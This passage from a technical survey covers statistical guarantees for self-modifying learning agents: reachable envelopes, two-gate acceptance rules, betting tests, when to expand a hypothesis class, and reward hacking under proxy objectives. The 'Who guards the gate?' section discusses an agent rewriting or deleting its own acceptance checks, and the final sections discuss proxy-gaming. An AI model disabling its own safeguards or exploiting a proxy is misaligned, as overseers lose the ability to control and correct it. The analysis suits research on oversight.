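Hypothesis i can bid one half from its allowance alone only once the number of rounds, N, satisfies ln(N) = i²/2. Hypothesis 10 therefore needs e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, rounds. At a billion rounds per second, that would take over 160,000 years.

Suppose hypothesis 1 promises 0.5 and always delivers it, while hypothesis 10 promises 0.9 and would always deliver that. No other hypothesis promises anything, and ties go to the hypothesis with the lower number. Hypothesis 1 then wins every round until about round e^50, and the agent earns 0.5 per round when it could have earned 0.9. When hypothesis 10 finally wins, it pays about 0.5 and receives 0.9, and this gain is enough for it to win every later round. The agent's average reward then rises towards 0.9, but doesn't reach 0.86 until round 10 × e^50. The agent satisfies both conditions throughout,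 and the theorem about guaranteed rewards holds for it.

The wait can be much shorter if rival bids are low. If the highest is 0.01, hypothesis 10 can win with a slightly higher bid and then build up wealth from its rewards. The wait also depends on the allowance. A(n, i) = 1/(√n·i²) satisfies the same requirements, but under it hypothesis i has received about 2√N/i² by round N. The table shows roughly when each hypothesis can first afford a bid of one half from its allowance alone.

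| Hypothesis | Allowance 1/(n·i²) | Allowance 1/(√n·i²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | round 90 | round 5 |
| 5 | round 270,000 | round 39 |
| 10 | round 5 × 10²¹ | round 625 |
| 20 | round 7 × 10⁸⁶ | round 10,000 |

The faster allowance has a looser bound on overestimation, but after a million rounds the bound is still only about 0.003 per round, compared with 0.00002 for the slower one. In this example, that difference is a small drawback compared with the benefit of finding the better option after several hundred rounds.

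The limit theorems apply equally to both agents, so they give no reason to prefer the faster one. Even mistakes throughout the first e^50 rounds would not affect these guarantees, just as they would not affect long-run average reward. Leike makes the same point about asymptotic optimality.

Some delay is unavoidable when the agent learns only by acting. If every hypothesis recommends a different option, trying the first i of them takes i rounds. With SRM, a hypothesis's position on the list added only a logarithmic term to the number of examples needed, because every example tested every rule. A list of all programs in order of length has about a billion entries before the first 30-bit program. Here, even with the faster allowance, a hypothesis in that position could wait about 6 × 10³⁴ rounds before it could bid one half.

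## Agents that enlarge their own class

An agent that can rewrite its own code can write new hypotheses itself, so it doesn't need a list drawn up in advance. It also decides which new hypotheses to adopt.

### Proving an immediate gain

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) models the agent as a learner that picks a rule from its current hypothesis class by empirical risk minimization (ERM) on m training examples. The agent also has a utility function, such as its accuracy on the data so far, that it can compute from finite evidence. It changes its class whenever it can formally prove that doing so would immediately raise its utility. A revised version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), changes some of the theorems in ways that matter below.

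The acceptance rule is a simpler relative of the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than keeping the current code and continuing to search for better rewrites. Wang and colleagues' agent only has to prove a gain on the evidence it already has, which can be very easy. If 1,024 cells fit the sample better than four, the calculation that shows this already proves higher utility. It proves nothing about the risk on new data, so requiring a proof doesn't protect the agent from overfitting.

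The agent may also change its network architecture, its training algorithm or the machine it runs on. Wang and colleagues reduce most of these cases to changes of hypothesis class, because learnability depends on which rules the agent can end up with. A loss of memory is an exception. The class of rules that output 1 for every whole number from some k upwards has a VC dimension of 1, but a machine with a fixed number of memory states can't store every possible k, so it can't learn all of these rules.

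### The reachable envelope

Uniform convergence bounds require a class that doesn't depend on the sample, but this agent's final class does. The solution is to take the union of all the classes that the agent's acceptance rule could lead it to use on some sample. This union, called the reachable envelope, depends on the starting class, the available changes and the utility function, but not on the data the agent receives.

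The main theorem is that the envelope is PAC learnable, with one sample size that works for every distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Suppose first that the envelope has finite VC dimension. By the usual VC bound, with high probability, the empirical risk of every rule in the envelope is within ε of its true risk. This holds for all the agent's possible paths at once, so neither the number of changes nor their order affects the bound. ERM in the final class therefore returns a rule whose true risk is at most 2ε above the best in that class, while ERM over the whole envelope would come within 2ε of the best rule the agent could ever have used.

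Now suppose the envelope's VC dimension is infinite. For any sample size m, there are 2m inputs that the envelope can label in every possible way. The no-free-lunch bound then implies that every learner does badly from m samples on some distribution that a rule in the envelope fits perfectly, so no sample size is enough for every distribution.

Both halves of the proof are standard results about a fixed class, and the theorem's contribution is to identify the class they apply to.

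### Small classes with a large union

Limiting the capacity of each class separately doesn't limit the capacity of the envelope. For example, if an agent's class always contains a single rule, each class has a VC dimension of 0, because one rule can't give the same point both labels. But if the agent can switch, for any sample, to the rule that memorizes the sample's labels and outputs 0 everywhere else, it will do so whenever the switch provably raises its accuracy on the sample.

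The envelope contains a memorizing rule for every possible sample, so its rules can produce every labeling of any finite set of inputs. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite.

The 2025 version of the theorem required only a common upper limit on the VC dimensions of the individual classes. The memorizing agent meets that condition with a limit of 0, so the condition isn't sufficient. The 2026 version uses the VC dimension of the union instead.

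Limiting a neural network to W weights bounds the VC dimension of each architecture separately, at most at order W·log W for a common type of network. An agent that can also rewire its network needs a bound that covers all permitted wirings together. Wang and colleagues call a capacity measure "envelope-valid" if it provides such a bound.

A union of finitely many classes has finite VC dimension if each class does. For example, a million classes of one rule each have a combined VC dimension of at most 19, because labelling 20 points in every possible way takes 1,048,576 rules. Guarantees are therefore much easier to give for an agent that can choose only among a limited number of modifications than for one that can write any program.

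### The two-gate rule

To keep the agent within a finite envelope, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests. The designer first chooses a family G of rules with a VC dimension of at most K and sets aside n_V validation examples that the agent doesn't train on. The starting class must lie within G. The gate then accepts a new class if

- ERM's choice from the new class has a validation error at least 2ε_V + τ below that of the current rule, and
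- the new class also lies within G.

Here τ is a safety margin, and ε_V is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ_V, validation error is within ε_V of the true risk for every rule in G. The new rule's risk can then exceed its validation error by at most ε_V, and the old rule's risk can fall short of its validation error by at most ε_V. So

R(new) ≤ R̂_V(new) + ε_V ≤ R̂_V(old) − ε_V − τ ≤ R(old) − τ.

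Every accepted change lowers the true risk by at least τ. The agent can reuse the same validation set for any number of changes, because the bound covers all of G from the start. This is true only if the designer chooses G, K and the thresholds without looking at the validation data.

The price is a demanding threshold. With all constants set to 1, K = 100 and a failure probability of 5%,

ε_V = √((100 + ln 20)/n_V),

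which is about 0.10 for 10,000 validation examples and 0.01 for a million. The required gain is more than twice as large, so it exceeds 0.20 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

The table shows the rule applied to the cell example with the boundary at 1/3. The agent starts with one cell and can only double the number of cells. The margin τ is 0.01, and the training sample is large enough for ERM to find the best rule in each class.

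| Validation examples | Required gain | Cells when the agent stops | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.213 | 1 | 0.367 |
| 100,000 | 0.074 | 2 | 0.233 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 8 | 0.133 |

With 10,000 validation examples, the first doubling would lower the risk by 0.133, but the gate rejects it. The gate would accept a jump from one cell to eight, which lowers the risk by 0.233. The rule therefore favours one large change over a series of small ones with the same result.

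The theorem also guarantees that the agent's final rule is close to the best in its final class, up to a term of order √((K + ln(1/δ))/m). The 2025 version compared it with the best rule in the whole family G, which is too strong a claim because the gate prevents harmful changes but doesn't ensure that the agent finds the good ones. For example, the agent in the first row keeps a risk of 0.367 however much training data it has, even when G includes 64-cell rules with a risk of 0.104.

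### How many changes can the gate accept?

A limit on the number of accepted changes follows directly. If h₀ is the initial rule and R* is the lowest risk in G, then N accepted changes lower the risk by at least N·τ in total. The risk can't fall below R*, so

N ≤ (R(h₀) − R*)/τ.

For a family G that stops at 64 cells, this gives (0.367 − 0.104)/0.01, or at most 26 changes.

If the agent uses the same validation set throughout, a tighter limit holds. Each accepted change must lower the validation error by 2ε_V + τ, and the error can't fall below zero. Starting from a validation error of 0.367, the agent can make at most one change with 10,000 validation examples and 12 with a million. The number of changes is limited even if τ is zero, no matter how many the agent proposes.

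### Tests that compare two rules at a time

The threshold is high because ε_V has to cover every rule in G. Testing one proposed rule against the current one needs much less data. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test of this kind for agents that rewrite their own prompts. The test runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining problem, it bets a fraction of an imaginary fortune, initially 1, that the new version is the correct one. The agent checks the fortune after every problem and accepts the change once it reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, even with repeated checking.

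In the cell example, the best rules with 8 and 16 cells disagree on a sixteenth of all inputs, and the 16-cell rule is right on about 63% of those. A test that stakes 27% of the fortune each time needs about 1,300 examples on average to accept the larger class. The two-gate rule with K = 100 needs about 1.5 million, even with no safety margin.

*PACE* also reports experiments without a proper test, in which small language models from the Qwen2.5 family revised their prompts for school mathematics problems and kept any revision that scored higher on the same 40 problems. When one real improvement was available among many useless revisions, 30–42% of the accepted revisions did not improve accuracy on a separate set of 120 problems. When no real improvement was available, the models still accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. With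 the betting test, the models accepted the real improvement and almost nothing else.

But a 5% failure probability applies to each proposal separately. If the agent tests 100 useless proposals, it may accept five of them. The proof also doesn't cover the effect of reusing the 40 problems to choose later proposals, so *PACE* relies on experiments for that part.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of error over the whole run by allowing the k-th test a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities sum to δ, as they do when SRM divides δ among its classes. If each test uses valid fresh evidence, the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ.

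This makes later improvements harder to accept. With δ = 0.05, the failure probability allowed for the tenth test is only 0.00045. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a small but real improvement passes a test of up to 512 observations 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level. No test at the stricter level could exceed 14.6% with that many observations.

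The loss can eventually end all progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from each test has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of accepted changes over an endless run is finite. Collecting more evidence for later tests can avoid this. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) likewise requires a safe gate to keep its total risk finite while the expected number of accepted improvements grows without limit. In its example with a million proposed changes, a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe gains at most about 87 units of utility, compared with about 500,000 for one that relies on proofs.

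### A ceiling near perfect performance

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a different rule, also called "Two-Gate", for an agent that edits its prompts, tools and code but not the underlying language model. The rule requires each edit to produce a large enough gain on tasks the agent used to fail, and it limits the average change in performance, in either direction, on tasks the agent used to complete. If the guaranteed gain on the failed tasks exceeds the largest loss allowed on the others, the edit must improve performance overall. With high probability, these guaranteed gains add up over all accepted edits.

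The rule stops accepting improvements when few failures remain. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks, and the rule allows an average change of 0.05 on the rest. Fixing every failure would gain 0.05, but changes on the other tasks could lose up to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. That leaves a guaranteed gain of only 0.0025, so if evaluation errors add up to 0.02, even a perfect repair can't pass. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest loss allowed, makes further improvement possible, so the limit is partly due to the test.

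### What an infinite envelope rules out

Wang and colleagues say that an agent with an infinite envelope has made learnable tasks unlearnable. This is too strong unless "learnable" means PAC learnable. SRM still learns the unlimited cell classes nonuniformly, although their VC dimension is infinite. But the agent no longer has a single sample size that is enough for every rule it might need.

A program can describe its hypothesis class only with a finite string of symbols, and there are countably many such strings, so a self-modifying program can reach only countably many classes. If each of these classes has finite VC dimension, their union (the envelope) is nonuniformly learnable.

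Some learner can then learn the envelope, but the agent itself may not. An agent that accepts any change that improves its fit performs a form of ERM over the envelope, and ERM can't nonuniformly learn a set of infinite VC dimension. The agent needs a capacity penalty or some other constraint on how it chooses changes.

One restraint is a cap K(m) on the class's VC dimension that rises with the training sample size m, like the growth schedule of a sieve. Wang and colleagues suggest making the cap proportional to √m. If K(m) = √m, the cap is 100 at 10,000 training examples and 1,000 at a million, while √(K(m)/m) falls from 0.10 to 0.03. Together, the classes allowed across all sample sizes have infinite VC dimension, but the bound still holds at each sample size, which gives a sequence of finite-sample guarantees instead of a single PAC guarantee.

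The validation set has to grow as well. If the cap rises to 1,000 while the validation set stays at 10,000 examples, ε_V is about 0.32 and a change must gain more than 0.63 to pass the gate, which no change in the cell example could do.

### Does the agent have to destroy its own guarantee?

Wang and colleagues also prove that the agent keeps increasing its capacity forever under two assumptions. The first is that from any class it reaches, the agent can find a change that raises the VC dimension by at least one without worsening the best fit to the data. The second is that its utility function rewards capacity for its own sake. Each such change then provably raises utility, so the agent accepts it, and after t changes the VC dimension is at least t higher than at the start.

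The result depends mainly on the second assumption. If utility depends only on fit to a fixed sample, the agent has no reason to keep expanding its class once its rule fits every example. It may have memorized the noise by then, but its capacity stops growing. If utility includes a penalty for capacity, the agent may stop much earlier. The result is an argument against rewarding an agent for the size of its model or its collection of tools, but it gives no reason to expect every self-modifying agent to expand without limit.

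Wang and colleagues argue that the harm from repeated expansion accumulates and that the tendency of large networks to find simple solutions can't prevent it. In one of their experiments, an agent that kept enlarging its class finished with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 under the two-gate rule. This result shows that uncontrolled growth can hurt, but it doesn't establish the general claim, since overfitting can be benign when the data are favourable.

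*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the boundary to whether people can still correct an agent. It argues that because human feedback is a learning signal, a finite amount of it may no longer generalize if the agent's capacity can grow without constraint. The theorem supports the worry that nobody can calculate in advance how much feedback will be enough. It doesn't imply that correction will fail, since SRM can learn even the unlimited cell classes.

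All of these results also assume that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. A self-modifying agent can easily violate this assumption by choosing which examples to collect. Wang and colleagues allow it to request more random examples or use data splits fixed in advance, but selecting examples by their labels requires a statistical correction. Guarantees are harder to give for an agent whose changes to itself alter the tasks it receives. Cai and colleagues give a bound for changing task distributions that subtracts the total amount of change from the guaranteed gain, so it guarantees no gain if the tasks change enough.

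### Who guards the gate?

The two-gate rule works only while the agent keeps it. An agent that can rewrite all its code could raise the cap, lower the validation threshold or delete either gate. If a separate check reviews changes to the rule, the agent might rewrite that check too, and the same problem applies to any further check added to protect it.

Wang and colleagues' revised theorem therefore requires gate integrity, meaning that either the agent can't change the gate or every permitted change to the gate must keep all reachable classes within the same capped family. In the second case, by induction, the guarantee holds after any number of changes, provided each new gate imposes the same requirement on its successors.

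This is only a partial answer, because something has to check that a proposed gate meets the requirement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic procedure can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any candidate procedure, one can write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the procedure is wrong either way. Keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists. Random decisions don't help either, because a deterministic procedure could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict.

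The gate can still be reliable if it is allowed to miss improvements. It could accept only changes that come with a proof it can check, as a Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. An agent that relies on a consistent formal system of the usual kind also faces the Löbian obstacle. The system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the agent can't approve a successor merely because the successor relies on the same system.

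Another option is to limit the number of candidates and the running time of each. The gate can then run them all and reliably find one that scores higher within the time limit, if one exists. The self-referential program no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit allows.

Designers mostly choose the simpler of Wang and colleagues' two options and put the gate where the agent can't change it. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of failure probabilities in a protected layer that candidate changes can't rewrite. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a working system whose improver can't edit its own acceptance criteria. A program checked this and four other properties for all 72 inputs the gate could receive. Under the gate, a small model's accuracy on held-out problems rose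 from 20% to 70%. The program's check covers the gate's logic, but it can't show that the evaluation that supplies the gate's inputs measures the right thing.

A gate that nobody can alter may still approve a series of changes that together make an agent worse. In an example from Moser and colleagues, an agent can solve all 20 of its tasks, but none within the gate's time limit. Each change lets the agent solve one task within the limit but makes it unable to solve another. After ten changes, its measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. The gate worked correctly every time, but an occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would have revealed the loss.

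## Deciding when a richer class is worth its cost

The theorems so far limit how fast a hypothesis class may grow, but they don't determine whether a particular failed prediction is a good reason to enlarge it. A gate compares a new class with the old one only after the agent has searched the new class for a good rule, and that search can take a lot of computation. An agent that searched after every mistake would waste most of its effort, because noise causes mistakes even when the rule is correct.

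### Surprise, evidence and value

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three quantities that could trigger growth. The first is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave the observed label. Suppose the learner knows the correct rule and noise flips 8% of labels. An unflipped label then has a surprise of 0.08 nats, and a flipped one has 2.5 nats. The chance of at least one flip in 40 labels is 96%, so a learner that expanded at the first large surprise would almost always expand within 40 labels, even though it already knew the correct rule.

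Evidence that the class is inadequate builds up when the learner's errors follow a pattern that no rule in the class can reproduce, such as the same wrong prediction whenever a given input appears. The value of expansion is the expected improvement in future predictions minus the penalty for opening the richer class. Expansion can have little value even when the evidence is strong, for instance when the learner has only two predictions left to make.

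### A test that holds at every step

To measure the evidence, Li and colleagues compare the best rule in the present class with a catch-all predictor. Unlike the catch-all in Bayesian philosophy, this one makes definite predictions. If an input has produced n labels so far and k of them were 1, it predicts 1 there with probability (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). The evidence after t labels is the ratio

E_t = (catch-all's probability for the labels so far) / (best-fitting rule's probability for them).

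The learner rejects its class when E_t reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability α of 5%.

A learner that repeats an ordinary significance test after every observation raises its risk of a false alarm far above the test's nominal level. The practice is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

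The ratio E_t avoids this problem. Suppose the class is correct and h is the true rule, and let M_t be the catch-all's probability for the labels so far divided by h's. M starts at 1, and each new label y multiplies it by U(y)/h(y), where U(y) and h(y) are the two probabilities for that label. If h is true, the expected value of this factor is

Σ h(y) · U(y)/h(y) = Σ U(y) = 1.

M therefore behaves like the imaginary fortune in *PACE*'s betting test when every bet is fair. The fortune is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 even if the betting stops when it reaches 20, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once.

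The learner doesn't know h, but the best-fitting rule gives the data at least as much probability as h does, so E_t never exceeds M_t. The chance that E_t ever reaches 20 is therefore also at most 5%, however often the learner checks. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) uses the same kind of comparison with the best-fitting member to test models for which the usual likelihood-ratio test is intractable.

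The guarantee makes the test slow. Suppose the class contains threshold rules on 16 inputs with 8% noise. Inputs 1 to 14 have each produced one label that fits the best threshold, and input 15 has produced two misses, labels that do not fit it. The catch-all starts at even odds on every input, so each fitting label multiplies E by 0.5/0.92. The two misses multiply it by 0.5/0.08 and 0.75/0.08. E is then about 0.011 and would not reach 20 until the sixth miss at input 15.

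The test also cannot detect an error at inputs the learner never observes. This is a particular risk for learners that choose their own experiments. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the learner can choose between two experiments. In the learner's class, an unknown number θ affects only the first experiment, and the second always has a mean of zero. A learner that always picks the experiment most informative about θ will never run the second one, even if the class is wrong there.

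Ma and colleagues' method therefore pairs each proposed change to the class with an experiment that could show whether the change is necessary. It enlarges the class only after a test like the one above rejects the current class, and it divides the false-alarm probability among successive classes. The method identified the missing mechanism in 89.5% of 400 simulated dynamical systems, using at most 32 experiments on each. When the class was already adequate, it made an unnecessary change 1.9% of the time, compared with 6.8% for a version that changed the class in response to large prediction errors.

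### When expansion pays

Rejecting a class doesn't settle whether to pay for a richer one. Suppose the learner has H predictions left, opening the richer class costs c, and the learner needs that class with probability p. If it does need the class, staying with the old one loses Δ per prediction. If it doesn't, expanding loses δ per prediction. Expanding now instead of never is then worth

H·(p·Δ − (1 − p)·δ) − c,

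which is positive when

p > (c/H + δ)/(Δ + δ).

The required probability rises with c/H, which is c divided by the number of predictions left. With Δ = 0.3, δ = 0.02 and c = 4, the learner should expand above a probability of 38% if it has 40 predictions left and above 69% if it has 20. With ten left, it should not expand even if it is certain, because the total gain would be 3, which is less than c. A trigger with a fixed evidence threshold can therefore be right for only one value of c/H.

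### The Structural Revision Environment

Li and colleagues built a small environment, the Structural Revision Environment, in which they could calculate the value of each action. It has 16 ordered inputs and two labels, and noise flips each label with probability 0.08. The current class contains threshold rules, which output 1 from some input upwards. The richer class adds interval rules, which output 1 between a lower and an upper end and 0 elsewhere. Each episode has one of four hidden causes:

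| Cause | Probability | True labels | Natural response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40% | follow a threshold | ignore the failures |
| Exception | 20% | follow a threshold, reversed at one or two inputs | patch those inputs |
| Drift | 15% | follow a threshold that moves once | re-estimate the threshold |
| Rule | 25% | follow an interval | expand the class |

For matched comparisons, Li and colleagues use the same sequence of inputs and the same flipped labels for all four causes, so a learner that reacts only to noise will behave the same way in each.

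The learner's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives each label, minus any penalties for its actions. It can keep its class, expand it, or patch an input by predicting its label from that input's record. It can also wait for one more label at an input announced in advance. The default penalties are 0.5 nats for patching, 4 for expanding and 0.1 for waiting.

There are only 7,352 possible combinations of cause and rule, so Li and colleagues can compute the exact posterior and use it to find the best single decision. For episodes with a decision at every step, their reference policy looks two steps ahead. In episodes short enough to solve completely, that policy came within 0.015 nats of the optimum.

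Patching changes the calculation because expansion now has a cheaper competitor. A patch corrects one input, whereas an interval rule also changes the prediction at every other input above its upper end, including inputs the learner has never seen. The two explain the observed failures about equally well, so the advantage of expanding comes from the n inputs that the interval covers and no patch does. If each of these costs the patched learner g nats per prediction on average, expansion beats patching when

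n·g·H > c_E − c_p,

where c_E is the price of expanding and c_p the price of patching.

With 20 predictions left, expanding is worthwhile if the price difference per prediction is at most 0.20 after repeatable failures at two inputs, 0.34 after three and 0.45 after four. At the default prices the difference is (4 − 0.5)/20 = 0.175, so failures at two inputs are enough. If the price of expanding were 8, the difference would be 0.375 and the learner would need failures at four inputs. The failures matter mainly for the size of the region they suggest. With failures at two inputs, one at each end of a region with nothing observed in between, the largest worthwhile price difference is 0.14 if the region contains only those two inputs and 0.68 if it contains five.

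### One history with several best actions

In Li and colleagues' main example, the learner has seen 16 labels. A threshold at 4 fits all of them except two at input 15, and input 16 has not come up yet. The posterior probability is 71% for an interval and 21% for an exception. The correct label at input 16 is 0 if the interval ends at 14 and 1 if input 15 is an exception.

Suppose 30 predictions remain, the penalties have their default values and the next label will come from input 16. The expected scores are −15.62 for keeping the class, −13.32 for expanding, −12.86 for patching and −12.53 for waiting. Waiting is best because the next label will help to show whether to patch or expand. Even after the 0.1 penalty for waiting, its score is 0.33 nats higher than that of patching, the best immediate action.

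If the next label comes from input 2 instead, every explanation predicts the same label, so waiting has no value and the best action is to expand immediately. With input 16 next, as the penalty for expanding rises from 0.5 to 16, the best action changes from expanding to waiting, and then to patching. The history and the posterior are the same in all these cases, so no rule based on evidence alone can choose correctly in every one.

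### Small transformers learn the trade-off

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to choose actions in this environment. The exact predictors supplied the label probabilities, so any loss came from bad decisions. The table gives the average loss per episode relative to the reference policy, over 120 combinations of prices and episode length.

| Policy | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Small transformers | 0.04–0.09 |
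| Policy that only counts failures and their repeats | 0.24 |
| Evidence trigger, re-tuned for each combination | 0.42 |
| Surprise trigger, re-tuned for each combination | 0.63 |
| Evidence trigger, one threshold | 1.19 |
| Never patching or expanding | 1.29 |
| Surprise trigger, one threshold | 2.31 |

With a single threshold, the evidence trigger is only slightly better than never revising, and the surprise trigger is much worse. The transformer at 0.09 learned from its score alone, without seeing the reference policy's actions. It patched without expanding in only 9% of exception episodes, compared with 41% for the reference. The transformers also responded too weakly to prices outside their training range, so they had not learned a fully general rule.

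Late expansion isn't always a mistake, since even the reference policy typically expands five steps after the first informative label. This is partly because a richer model needs time to overtake a simpler one, as in the catch-up phenomenon. After further training without interval episodes, transformers that only predicted labels recognized intervals about seven steps later than before. An exact Bayesian with a much lower prior for intervals behaved the same way, and a few hundred steps of the original training reversed the delay in the transformers.

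### Language models given the same choice

Li and colleagues also tested 13 versions of the open language models OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave the past labels, the prices, the number of predictions left and the next input. In the OLMo 3 Instruct versions, the probability of expanding differed by at most one percentage point across the four causes, and the other models behaved similarly.

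The failures did affect the models' label predictions, which had moved towards the interval rule in 53–65% of cases where expansion was the best action. Yet ten of the 13 models never favoured expanding in these cases. Listing the failures in the prompt didn't help. A full description of the four causes made most models readier to expand, but no more so when the true rule was an interval than when it wasn't. In Qwen 3 8B, which Li and colleagues added for some tests, the probability of expanding rose from about 2% to 71% regardless of the cause.

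The models did respond to the expected gain per prediction from expanding when the prompt stated it. An ideal learner would require twice the gain if the price doubled, which corresponds to a price sensitivity of 1. In 11 models, the price sensitivity was between −0.28 and 0.22, and the number of predictions left also had little effect. They behaved roughly as if they expanded whenever the stated gain passed a fixed threshold.

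Reasoning before answering largely fixed this. Qwen 3 8B and two versions of OLMo 3 Think had price sensitivities of 1.12, 0.99 and 0.85, and gave roughly the right weight to the number of remaining predictions. But reasoning did not enable Qwen to estimate the gain from the past labels. It was only 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to expand for an interval than for a matched threshold. When the price rose from 1 to 16, its probability of expanding in interval episodes fell from 10% to 5%, while the reference's fell from 93% to 3%. The OLMo models ran out of tokens before finishing their reasoning on this version, so this result comes from Qwen alone.

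### What carries over to larger problems

A toy environment can show that a fixed evidence threshold can fail, because that takes only one counterexample. The patch-or-expand formula also works fairly well in two other small environments with different kinds of rules. But the learner knows the price of expanding and the horizon, and the richer class is ready to use with a correct prior, so expanding has no drawback beyond its price. In most applications a richer class can also overfit, so a learner would still need safeguards such as capacity caps.

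Results from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are also weak evidence about the most capable models. Li and colleagues found the same basic failure in OLMo models with 32 billion parameters, whose decisions still barely depended on the cause. Even without reasoning, these models responded more proportionately to a stated gain, but their responses were small. Raising the price from 0.5 to 16 lowered the reasoning-trained versions' probability of expanding by only 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 70 for the reference.

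No published result settles this question for the leading models on this environment, but related tasks offer some indirect evidence. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gives open and frontier reasoning models one token budget for a whole exam. The models use too much of it on the early questions and adjust little for how many points each question is worth. Weighing a gain stated in the prompt may therefore be easier for them than dividing computation among many problems.

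Results on inference are more encouraging. In a pilot for *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated discovery tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 problems in the hardest tier, compared with 79 for an oracle and 32 and 7 for two smaller models. Sol ran with a different interface and more reasoning effort, so its advantage may not come from size alone. Solving these tasks also doesn't show that a model can judge when a richer class is worth adopting.

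In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) test whether larger models can construct the richer class themselves. They teach an agent that every visible object in a simulated world is a separate individual, although several objects can secretly belong to the same individual. Eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave up the false assumption in 46% of episodes on average when they had to find the explanation themselves. None introduced the hidden individuals or rewrote the variables to fit them.

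Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two stronger systems that ran in their developers' own agent software, got further. Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote the variables in five of eight such episodes, but neither system proposed the hidden individuals. When the experimenters gave the 11 models the missing concepts, the models requested 15 interventions per episode instead of 5, but made only about one more of the 18 possible discoveries.

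## Larger policy classes under an imperfect objective

The safeguards described so far measure a richer class against the objective the learner was given. That objective is usually a measurable proxy for the designers' true objective. For example, a planner who wants short journeys might reward a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic. If the two differ, a learner can satisfy every consistency theorem and still get worse at what its designers wanted.

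### Noise and misspecification

A policy's score can mislead in two ways. The measured score differs from the policy's proxy value because data are finite, and the proxy value differs from the true value. Suppose that for every policy in the class, the first difference is at most ε and the second at most Δ, and that the search finds a policy whose score is within s of the highest. Then

true value of best policy − true value of chosen policy ≤ 2ε + 2Δ + s.

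The errors count twice for the same reason as in ERM. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a bound of this form and notes that faster search reduces only s. More data and slow enough growth reduce ε. Neither reduces Δ, which cannot fall as the class grows because it is the largest difference over policies in the class.

The cell example with the boundary at 1/3 shows what this can do if, as before, the person labelling the examples also labels every x above 0.8 as 1. With unlimited data, ERM gives each cell the label that the labeller uses most often there. Leaving aside random label noise, the resulting rules are wrong on these shares of inputs:

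| Cells | Wrong by the labeller's standard | Wrong by the correct standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| 8 | 0.092 | 0.292 |
| 16 | 0.033 | 0.208 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.200 |

Two cells work best because they are too coarse to reproduce the labeller's mistake. Going from two cells to four brings the rule much closer to the labeller's standard but doubles its true error. This increase does not come from having too little data, unlike the increases that can occur under a correct objective.

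### The best score never falls

When a policy class grows, every old policy remains available, so the highest proxy value in the class cannot fall, but the true value of the policy that attains it can. Suppose a class contains three policies with proxy and true values (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A learner that maximizes the proxy chooses the third. If the class then gains a policy with values (4, 0), the learner switches to it, and the true value drops from 3 to 0. The two-gate rule would not necessarily prevent this, because its validation examples also measure the proxy.

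Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes the policies a class contains from those an optimizer finds in it. A weak search that stops within 1 of the highest proxy value might keep the policy with values (3, 3). Wahi also notes that a large difference between the objectives can be harmless. If the proxy overstates every policy's value by 100, Δ is 100, but the two objectives rank all policies identically.

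### Hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore base their definition on rankings. Two objectives are hackable on a policy set if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

proxy value of π′ > proxy value of π, and true value of π′ < true value of π.

Otherwise they are unhackable. The first three policies in the example above form an unhackable set, and adding the fourth makes it hackable.

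Enlarging a policy set can destroy unhackability but never restore it. If π and π′ satisfy the two inequalities in a small set, they also belong to every larger set containing it, and their values are the same there. Restoring unhackability therefore requires removing policies or changing the objective.

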